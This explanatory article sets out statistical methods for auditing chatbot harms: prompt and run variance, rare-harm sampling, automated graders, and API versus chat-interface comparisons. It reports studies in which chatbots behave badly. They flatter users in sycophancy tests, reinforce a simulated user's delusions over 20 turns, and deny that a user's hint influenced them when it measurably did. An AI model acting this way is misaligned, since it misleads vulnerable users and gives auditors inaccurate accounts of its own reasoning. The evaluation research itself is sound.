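*B*, the variance between prompts, measures how widely the harm rates for different wordings spread around their average. *W*, the average variance within a prompt, comes from chance differences between runs. The standard error is the square root of the total. Runs may not be independent if a chat interface carries over context from earlier conversations, or if the provider updates the model partway through testing.

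When every answer is either harmful or harmless, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the harm rate. For a harm rate of 20%, the total is 0.16. If *B* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.15, the harm rates of individual wordings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so rates of 10% or 30% would not be unusual. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 queries.

| Design | *B*/*m* | *W*/(*mk*) | Standard error |
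|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 repeats | 0.01 | 0.00015 | 10 points |
| 40 prompts, 25 repeats each | 0.00025 | 0.00015 | 2 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 1.3 points |

An auditor who uses one prompt may not notice the problem. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives about 1.3 points for those 1,000 answers, roughly an eighth of the true standard error.

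Running 1,000 prompts once each gives the most precise average, but only repeating prompts can show which wordings have higher harm rates. With 40 prompts and 25 repeats of each, the auditor should expect the 40 observed harm rates to have a variance of *B* + *W*/25, or 0.016. Subtracting *W*/25, the 0.006 that comes from chance, leaves *B*, the true variance between wordings, which is 0.01. Without this subtraction, the auditor would overestimate how much wording affects the harm rate.

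The value of repeats depends on the task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in a coding test, depending on the model. Compared with running each question once, unlimited repeats of the same questions would shrink the standard error by only 23% at the low end of that range and 3% at the high end. In the bank example, the share is only 6%, and unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by three-quarters. Random variation between runs also matters in creative tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which collected 12,000 answers about unusual uses for plastic bottles, differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance, enough for some comparisons based on single answers to be noise.

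When an audit covers many questions, differences in their difficulty are a third source of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the effects of question, wording and run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that meaning-preserving changes explained nearly half of the variance in performance in *Brittlebench*. This figure is an upper limit because the share that *Brittlebench* attributes to wording also includes any variation between runs.

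Auditors also have to decide how far to generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The auditor can leave *B*/*m* out of the margin of error if a contract requires the bank's chatbot to pass 40 particular questions, but should include it when describing how the chatbot treats customers.

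Published results often leave out some sources of uncertainty. Messing re-examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The published margins of error reflected only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. With those margins, four of the 16 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were distinguishable. None were after Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

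### Harms too rare to see

If a harm occurs in 1% of answers, an auditor who collects 300 independent answers has a 5% chance of seeing none, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. Finding no failures in 300 answers is therefore compatible with a rate near 1%. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the auditor needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

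Repeating the same wordings can give an auditor false confidence. If 1% of wordings always produce the harm and the rest never do, an auditor who sends 300 different wordings once each has a 95% chance of finding it. Sending 30 wordings ten times each takes the same number of queries but gives only a 26% chance.

Rare harms matter because so many people use these systems. A chatbot that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million will give one harmful answer a day on average. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much is missed by checking only one answer per request. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. For each request, they compared one answer, produced by always picking the most likely token, with 10,000 answers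 sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader labeled the answers as harmful or harmless, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. OLMo 3's figure is low, so false alarms were probably rarer than that, at least for its answers.

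Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They adjusted the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the adjustment. The estimate is

(1/*k*) Σ *h<sub>i</sub>* × *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)/*q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*),

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if answer *x<sub>i</sub>* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and *q* is the probability for the adjusted model. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the adjusted model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely from the original. The estimated harm rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

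An auditor needs the model's weights to do this, so an outsider testing the bank's chatbot could not. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explores another way to use a fixed budget. It uses the results of a few early runs and similarities between prompts to decide which of the prompts that have not yet failed should get more runs. This targeting suits an auditor who wants to find failures, but it would exaggerate the overall harm rate unless the auditor corrected for running the suspicious prompts more often.

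### From forced choices to open answers

Early audits of political bias often gave models a questionnaire. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of one such questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice.

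The researchers first removed the instruction to choose. Both versions of GPT-4 then gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer only 76% of the time. Of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 argued both sides and only six were refusals. Forcing a choice had therefore created positions that the models did not take by default.

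They then restored the forced choice and tried ten minor rewordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. Its two most distant overall results were further apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The models' positions changed again when they could answer in their own words.

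Röttger and colleagues used temperature zero, so random variation between runs does not explain these changes. But at temperature zero, when two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can reverse the result. The number of contradictions therefore shows that the test was unreliable, but not how strongly each wording affected the model.

They recommended that evaluators use prompts resembling real use, test many wordings, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. Later researchers have been quicker to repeat and reword prompts than to allow open answers. Several large audits from 2026 collected tens of thousands of decisions but still made the model pick a side.

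### Turning "should" into "should not"

One such audit tested whether models gave consistent answers when a statement changed from positive to negative. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposed decision, which the researchers worded in four ways:

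- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

They collected 30 samples per condition, usually at temperature 0.7, and obtained 39,975 usable decisions. They counted agreement with a positive statement, or disagreement with a negative one, as endorsing the action. For each model and dilemma, they subtracted the lowest endorsement rate among the four wordings from the highest. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means it completely reversed the decision.

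The average score was 0.52. It was 0.81 for small open models and 0.36 for both US and Chinese commercial models. Running some of the models at temperature zero did not remove the effect, so random sampling was not the only cause.

The measure overstates instability somewhat, because the highest of four noisy rates will usually exceed the lowest even when the wording has no effect. If a model endorsed an action half the time under every wording, 30 samples per wording would give an average score of about 0.19. That is too small to explain an average of 0.52, but it is close to Elkins and Chun's upper limit of 0.2 for calling a model robust.

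A second paper, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), corrects for this bias and examines what the decisions meant. It covers about 27,000 decisions by 16 models on the same dilemmas. The table shows how often each group of models appeared to endorse the action, averaged over all 14 dilemmas.

| Wording | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
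| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it requires the action | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it requires the action | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models seem to have tended to disagree with statements however they were worded. They agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements. With consistent views and a forced choice, they would have agreed with one version and disagreed with the other, so the two percentages would add up to about 100%. A tendency to disagree is a simpler explanation for their apparent support for robbery when the prompt advised against it than a change of view.

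Two trained people read 198 answers, including the reasoning after each decision, to determine what the models had advised. Of the 102 answers the agree-or-disagree method counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action. In 25 of those, the model's reasoning opposed it. Across all models, the human-coded endorsement rate was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the last wording in the table.

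Wording therefore still mattered, but much of the large variation in the small models' answers came from forcing them to agree or disagree. The models also had to state their decision before giving any reasons, so the test measured their immediate answers. A customer who asked the bank's chatbot the same question would normally get an explanation, and might come away with different advice than the one-word answer suggests.

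### Pushing a model in both directions

Users also add hints about the answer they want. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested each hint in both directions. In one task, a model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. The researchers recorded its choices without a hint, with a hint favouring one group, and with the same hint favouring the other. A typical hint was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name.

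The researchers tested five model families, with and without reasoning, and used seven kinds of hint. They varied the group sizes, posed each comparison eight times and reversed the order of the options in half the runs. They also adapted the bias benchmark *BBQ* and a set of everyday moral dilemmas. To estimate chance variation, they repeated all the tests that had no hint.

| Test | Average shift after a hint | Average shift when repeated without a hint |
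|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| *BBQ* | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

Testing hints in only one direction would have missed that a model can respond more strongly to one hint than to its opposite. Suppose a model chooses the old group 50% of the time without a hint, 70% when the user favours the old and 45% when the user favours the young. An auditor would call the model easily swayed after trying only the first hint, but fairly steady after trying only the second. In the first two tests, about 40% of the conditions that looked neutral without a hint showed a significant imbalance between the effects of the two hints.

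Some hints backfired. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% in the first test and 10.5% in *BBQ* went against the hint, but almost none did in the everyday dilemmas. The researchers questioned models about a sample of these cases, and in 78% of the significant backfires, the models identified the hint but denied that it had affected them. Asking a model whether a prompt influenced it is therefore a poor substitute for running the comparison.

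A hint adds information, and a chatbot often ought to take account of what its user wants, so these shifts are not errors in the same sense as contradictory answers to "should" and "should not". Blandfort and colleagues also removed the "unknown" option from *BBQ*, which forced models to choose between two social groups when they might have declined. The results are good evidence that a score from a prompt without context may not hold once users add their own opinions, but they don't show how often the bank's customers would receive worse advice.

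### A hundred answers to one scenario

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models to act as robots deciding whom to help first. The nine scenarios covered care, education and public services, and required choices between larger and smaller groups, younger and older people, and people of higher and lower status. They used four languages and four prompt styles, and ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

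In 52% of the 576 combinations, the model made the same choice all 100 times, even at temperature 0.7, so there was almost no chance variation for the repeats to average out. A hundred identical answers show that the model probably makes the other choice less than about 3% of the time for that exact prompt, but they don't show what it would choose in a slightly different situation.

Whom the models favoured depended heavily on the situation. GPT-4o tended to favour a homeless patient over a chief executive when a robot had to choose one of them for a rehabilitation session, but it usually favoured a celebrity over an ordinary traveller when the choice was whom to rebook. In Chinese, models strongly favoured the young in 14 of 16 combinations involving care, but leaned towards the old in 13 of 16 involving public services.

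The audit used only one scenario for each type of choice in each setting, so it can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the story's details. For the same number of queries, Ng and Kasneci could have run ten scenarios ten times each. They chose a small set that they could base on published reviews of how people use robots, which made the scenarios more realistic but left the variance between scenarios unmeasured.

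They also always listed the larger, younger or higher-status option first. To check whether this affected the results, they lowered the rate of choosing the first option by 5 or 10 points everywhere, and their main conclusions still held. But an order effect that varied between languages or scenarios could still have distorted the comparisons. Reversing the order in half the runs, as Blandfort and colleagues did, would have prevented this without requiring more runs.

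### Checking automated graders against people

Auditors who let models answer freely often use an automated grader, a language model that scores the answers, because 57,600 long answers are too many for people to read. Collecting more answers does not reduce the grader's error rates. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is 20%, the measured rate will be 22%, which is close. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 6%, and roughly 85% of the flagged answers will be harmless.

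A grader can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose 20% of the answers given to each of two customer groups are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers in both. If it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers to one group and 10% of those to the other, perhaps because it misreads a dialect, the measured harm rates will be 22% and 26%. More queries would only make this false gap look more certain.

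The choice of grader can affect the result more than any other part of the design. Messing had three graders judge 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders' average scores accounted for 44% of the variance in the final result, and disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. The wording of the graders' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. Using three graders and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would require 120 times as many judgments as using one grader and one wording once, and would reduce the error by only another 5%.

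Averaging several graders reduces the influence of any one of them, but the auditor needs human judgements to correct a mistake they all make. Elkins and Chun set a test in advance for whether a grader could replace their human readers. The readers had sorted answers into five categories: supporting the action, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, being uncertain, and refusing or giving no valid answer. GPT-4o mini's classifications matched theirs 81% of the time, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal.

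They had chosen to measure graders by macro-F1 score, which would expose this problem. An F1 score combines the share of a category's cases that the grader finds with the share of the grader's labels for that category that are correct. The macro-F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, with rare categories counting as much as common ones. GPT-4o mini scored about 0.88 on both supporting and opposing, but its macro-F1 was 0.35, half the 0.70 it needed to pass. An auditor who had looked only at overall agreement might have accepted a grader that could not recognise a refusal to take sides.

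The human labels also need checking. If people cannot agree on what counts as harmful, a grader that matches one person's labels reproduces that person's opinion. The two readers independently chose the same category for 82% of answers. The project leader settled their disagreements and recorded the reasons.

Auditors should also test the grader's instructions. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), researchers tried 100 versions of a prompt for classifying 100 comments, ran each version 50 times on two Mistral models, and compared the results with those of trained human coders. Most versions were about 75% accurate, but some performed much worse. The more accurate versions also varied less between runs. But a consistent grader isn't necessarily right, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

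An auditor who has both human and automated labels for a random sample can use them to correct the overall automated result. Suppose the grader flags 22% of all answers as harmful. In a random sample of 500, it flags 23%, while people label 20.5% as harmful. The grader overcounts by 2.5 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 19.5%. Elkins and Chun suggest a method of this kind, prediction-powered inference, for extending their human labels to all their data. With the error rates in the earlier example, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for an estimate from the 500 human labels alone.

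The sample needs enough cases from each group and prompt type the auditor wants to compare. In Elkins and Chun's study, the agree-or-disagree method matched human judgements of endorsement well for the Chinese models but poorly for the small open ones. A single accuracy figure for all the models would have hidden this weakness in the small open models, where the reported instability was greatest.

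### Reporting the worst answers as well as the average

Averaging over many runs and wordings can hide the answers that do the most damage. Two chatbots might each give harmful advice 20% of the time, but the first does so at that rate for every wording, while the second always does so for one wording in five and never for the rest. Customers who use a bad wording with the second chatbot will get harmful advice every time they repeat the question. If those customers mostly write in imperfect English, the average also hides discrimination.

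Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change a model's estimated harm rate. They had another model, Grok 3, rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5 7B's estimated harm rate was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most harmful rewrite. That was the highest rate among the 25 rewrites, so it doesn't indicate the typical effect of rewording.

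The objection is therefore right about reports that give only an average. But a report that gives only the worst result has its own problem, because the worst result depends on how hard the auditor looked. If *F* is the share of wordings with a harm rate at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen wordings exceeds the limit is

1 − *F*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose 1% of wordings have a harm rate above 10%. An auditor who tries ten wordings has a 10% chance of including at least one of them, while an auditor who tries 100 has a 63% chance. The second auditor's report may look more alarming even though the chatbot is the same.

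Angell and colleagues used this relationship to accurately predict the worst harm rates among wordings they had set aside. However, they split the rewrites at random, so different versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the worst result for a new subject would be harder.

Luck also affects which prompt looks worst. If an auditor ran 1,000 wordings ten times each, and every one had a true harm rate of 20%, the worst wording would almost certainly produce at least six harmful answers out of ten. The auditor should therefore run the worst prompts again and report the new results, since the original ones probably overstate the harm rate.

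For the bank's chatbot, a useful report would give the average harm rate with its margin of error, the share of wordings whose harm rate exceeds a limit set in advance, and the number of wordings and runs behind both figures. It would also include the worst answers, after a person had confirmed that they were harmful. The auditor should search separately for any harm so serious that one case would matter, such as advice that leads a customer to lose their home. If that search finds nothing, the report should state the highest rate that it could have missed.

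## Auditing the product people use

The bank's customers type into a chat window, but researchers mostly send their prompts through an API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. Such studies describe what customers encounter only if the chat window and the API give similar answers. In 2026 several teams sent the same prompts through both, and the answers often differed.

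### Running an audit through the chat window

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the method in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They opened new accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using the same paid plan for all accounts with each provider. They switched off memory, chat history and, where they could, tools such as web search. Gemini offered no way to switch off search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the API and the chatbot interface, with a request not to use it. They used a new browser profile for each of the five runs and a new chat for each prompt.

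Because providers can update a model at any time, the researchers' software waited until every chat window and API connection was ready with the same question, then submitted them all within seconds. It typed the prompts rather than pasting them because one interface turned long pasted text into a file attachment. It then saved each finished page, and a second program removed the buttons, citations and formatting so that the same grading procedure could score answers from both the chat windows and the APIs. A person checked 1,280 answers, mostly ones that the procedure had marked wrong or unreadable, and agreed with its reading of 98.7% of them.

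These controls help an auditor compare the two routes, but they also remove features that real customers have. To learn what a long-standing customer sees, an auditor should leave memory and search on and report having done so. Auditors should also record the location they query from. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, queried 15 models from 12 places and found that the moderation of sensitive topics varied substantially by location.

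### Seven chatbots by two routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, through both the API and the chat interface. Six benchmarks covered general abilities such as mathematics and common sense, and three covered social bias, sycophancy and specialist knowledge. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Every system did worse in its chat interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The difference was significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the API had the higher score in 40 of those.

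The sycophancy test produced the largest gap between the API and the interface. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version told by the other party. A model that says the narrator was not in the wrong in both versions is siding with whoever is asking. On average, the systems avoided this in 79% of pairs through the API and 67% through the interface. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 73% to 44%. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points.

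Each question in the social bias test, *BBQ*, follows a short story about two people who differ in, for example, age or race. The possible answers are one person, the other, or "Not enough information". Some stories don't give enough information to answer, and a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The researchers used 200 of the test's 58,492 questions.

| System | Correct through the API (rank) | Correct through the interface (rank) |
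|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% (1) | 93.7% (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% (2) | 93.1% (3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% (3) | 91.3% (4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% (4) | 91.0% (5) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% (5) | 90.8% (6) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% (6) | 93.9% (1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% (7) | 84.0% (7) |

Six systems did worse through the interface, but GPT-5.3 Instant did better and moved from sixth place to first. An auditor choosing between the two OpenAI systems would therefore prefer a different one depending on whether the test used the interface. The scores don't show how much of each change involved stereotypes, because a model also loses marks for answering "Not enough information" when the story gives the answer.

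The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is

1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the change in a system's rank. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. In the table, the squared changes add up to 30, of which GPT-5.3 Instant contributes 25, so the correlation is 1 − 180/336, or 0.46.

The correlation averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks and was lowest where the systems had nearly equal scores. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On the specialist knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. Chance can easily reorder systems that are a point apart, so the average of 0.52 is a better reason to distrust small leads on a leaderboard than to think the two routes give wholly different results.

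GPT-5.3 Instant's improvement on *BBQ* is also less certain than it looks. In a separate check, the researchers ran the test from three ChatGPT accounts, which scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The account that scored 90.7% did slightly worse than the API. The differences between accounts were not statistically significant, but an auditor with only one account could have reported that ChatGPT did either better or worse than the API.

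Answers through the interface were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement measures how often two runs of the same question give the same result. If a system answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, six of the ten pairs of runs agree, so its agreement is 60%. Average agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface. The widest gap was for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, where agreement fell from 95.9% to 77.5% and the score from 94% to 75%. An auditor therefore needs to run each question more times through the interface, where each run takes longer.

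According to the paper's methods section, every prompt started a new chat, but an appendix contradicts this by describing the *BBQ* questions as following one another in a session with a growing history. In extra runs with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored within a point of their main interface results, so a growing history probably did not cause the gap.

### Copied prompts and settings

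The difference between the API and the chat interface would matter less if an auditor could make the API behave like the interface. The obvious way to try is to add the interface's hidden system prompt to API requests. Wang, Baumann and colleagues did this for five of the systems, using copies of the prompts they found online. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as those from the interface, with test-retest agreement of 95.4%.

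Adding the copied prompts did not close the accuracy gap with the interface. The paper reports an average gap, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Its results for individual benchmarks give lower averages, about 3.8 without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but still show a gap. On the sycophancy test, the prompts lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score from 86% to 56%, below the interface's 67%. They raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 79% to 88%, further from the interface's 68%. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

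Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how much the models reasoned significantly affected accuracy in only one of eight comparisons. But the researchers tested these settings on just two benchmarks, *BBQ* and a sentence-completion test, so the results don't show whether the settings could explain the much larger gap in sycophancy.

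Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the same model answered through both the app and the API, which is the study's main limitation. The researchers matched each chatbot to the closest model name in the provider's documentation. If a provider runs a different version in its app, some of the gap comes from the model and not from anything built around it. The study is therefore strong evidence that API scores are an imperfect guide to the product, but weaker evidence for Neumann and Singh's argument that middle layers change the outcome.

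### Results that point in different directions

Klem and Peters ran the same kind of sycophancy test on a larger scale, with 1,000 pairs of posts and four chatbots. They also used 1,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o grade whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. They sent every prompt once through the API and three times through the chat interface. They collected 57,000 responses in all, including API runs at temperature zero.

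| Chatbot | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic through the interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These overall rates combine the four measures. The largest single difference came from DeepSeek, which sided with both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% through the interface. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, since the three interface runs led to the same conclusion in 15 of the 16 comparisons between the API and the interface. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but that would not explain why the same company's API and interface behaved so differently.

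The two teams got different results for ChatGPT. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both parties 24 points more often through the interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues used posts from the same benchmark and a model with the same version number, and found a statistically insignificant difference of three points in the other direction. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the results. The teams may have used different instructions, subscription plans or dates. A result from a chat interface therefore applies to the configuration tested at that time, even when another study gives the model the same name.

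Other behaviours differ between the API and the interface. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* reported in 2026 that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API.

The evidence on content moderation is less convincing. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the web interface, and collected one response per statement from each. They concluded that the web interfaces were consistently more restrictive, but the size of the difference depended on who judged the responses.

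| Judge | Gemini: web more restrictive | Gemini: API more restrictive | ChatGPT: web more restrictive | ChatGPT: API more restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The annotators, who were among the paper's authors and worked together, saw almost no difference. A split of six to four could easily arise by chance. A fourth judge, a program trained to recognise moderated text, gave the opposite result for Gemini, labelling 89% of API responses as moderated and 78% of web responses. The researchers had also placed one instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message on the web, which could itself change the answers. The study therefore does not show that either company moderates its web interface more strictly than its API.

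### Twenty-turn conversations

All these comparisons used a single question and answer, but some harms develop over a longer exchange, such as when a chatbot gradually encourages a user's delusion. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model, Kimi K2, play the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Each of the 14 opening messages suggested a delusion, a conspiracy theory or a more open-ended speculation. In one, the user had slept for two hours and believed that lifts were stopping at whichever floors the user thought of.

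Each opening started four conversations, one for each combination of model and route. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. Two assistants graded each conversation for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could record several instances in one reply. The table shows the average total per turn.

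| Model and route | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat interface | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat interface | 2.3 | 3.2 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than through the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse through the app, but with 14 conversations in each row, chance could easily explain its difference in harmful behaviour. An API test would have exaggerated how much safer the newer model was for people using the app.

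The models' behavior also changed during the conversations, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT-4o began with far more delusion reinforcement and escalation through the API than through the chat interface, but the levels had converged after turn 15. An audit of only the first five turns would therefore find a large gap, even though little or none remained in the last five. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, whereas ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is more useful to someone whose condition is getting worse.

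The researchers also compared their API results from October 2025 with results from August for the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October, that ratio had approximately reversed. OpenAI says this endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests, points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it could change while the name stayed the same.

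Kirgis and colleagues may have introduced some error by accessing OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter for their audit after its results differed from those of the providers' own APIs by up to ten points on a 100-point scale.

The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviours. Agreement was good for referrals to help (0.68), poor for sycophancy (0.21) and almost absent for harmful advice (0.09), so the findings about referrals are the most dependable. Both human graders and a third grader, GPT-5, agreed on whether harmful or protective behaviour was more common in each row of the table.

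### What simulated users can stand in for

Simulated users are useful for finding ways a chatbot can fail. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, they can respond to whatever the chatbot says. They can also repeat a conversation many times, and using them spares vulnerable people from an experiment that might harm them.

But the results depend on the character Kimi K2 plays. Kirgis and colleagues told it to be a trusting "seeker" who would let the chatbot lead the conversation into delusional thinking but would not take it there first. This tests how ChatGPT treats a suggestible person. Because the researchers did not calibrate the character against real conversations, the test doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's users are like that, or how often their conversations lead to delusional thinking.

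The simulated user could also be unconvincing. In one conversation, it agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while continuing to chat. ChatGPT-5 responded positively and did not question this. A real person in a crisis might stop typing, get angry or come back the next day, but each 20-turn conversation covered only one session.

Simulated conversations also create a statistical problem, because the turns within a conversation are not independent observations. Two conversations with the same opening diverge as soon as the chatbot gives different replies, because the user then says different things. One unlucky answer at turn 2 can affect the next 18 turns, so 20 turns in one conversation provide much less evidence than 20 separate conversations. Kirgis and colleagues ran one conversation for each opening and route, so they could compare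 averages over the 14 openings but could not tell whether the route or chance caused the difference for any single opening. Several conversations for each opening and route would have let them distinguish the two effects.

A language model is also a poor substitute for users' own judgement of the answers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied personalised research assistants with real users and found problems that offline tests had missed. It also tested four automated graders on predicting which outputs the users would find satisfactory, and none did better than always guessing the more common verdict.

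### Memory and personalisation

Wang, Baumann and colleagues switched memory off, so their 3.4-point gap doesn't include the effect of memory, one of the biggest differences between a chatbot and an API. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, which had real histories, and return the answers. They compared these answers with those from repeated API calls to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which the model knew nothing about the user.

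For all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, real users received more varied answers than the API gave. When asked to recommend companies, the API suggested Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% for users' own accounts. The other four prompts were benchmark questions, which the researchers had chosen because the API already gave varying answers to them. On one medical question, each of the four possible answers went to at least one user.

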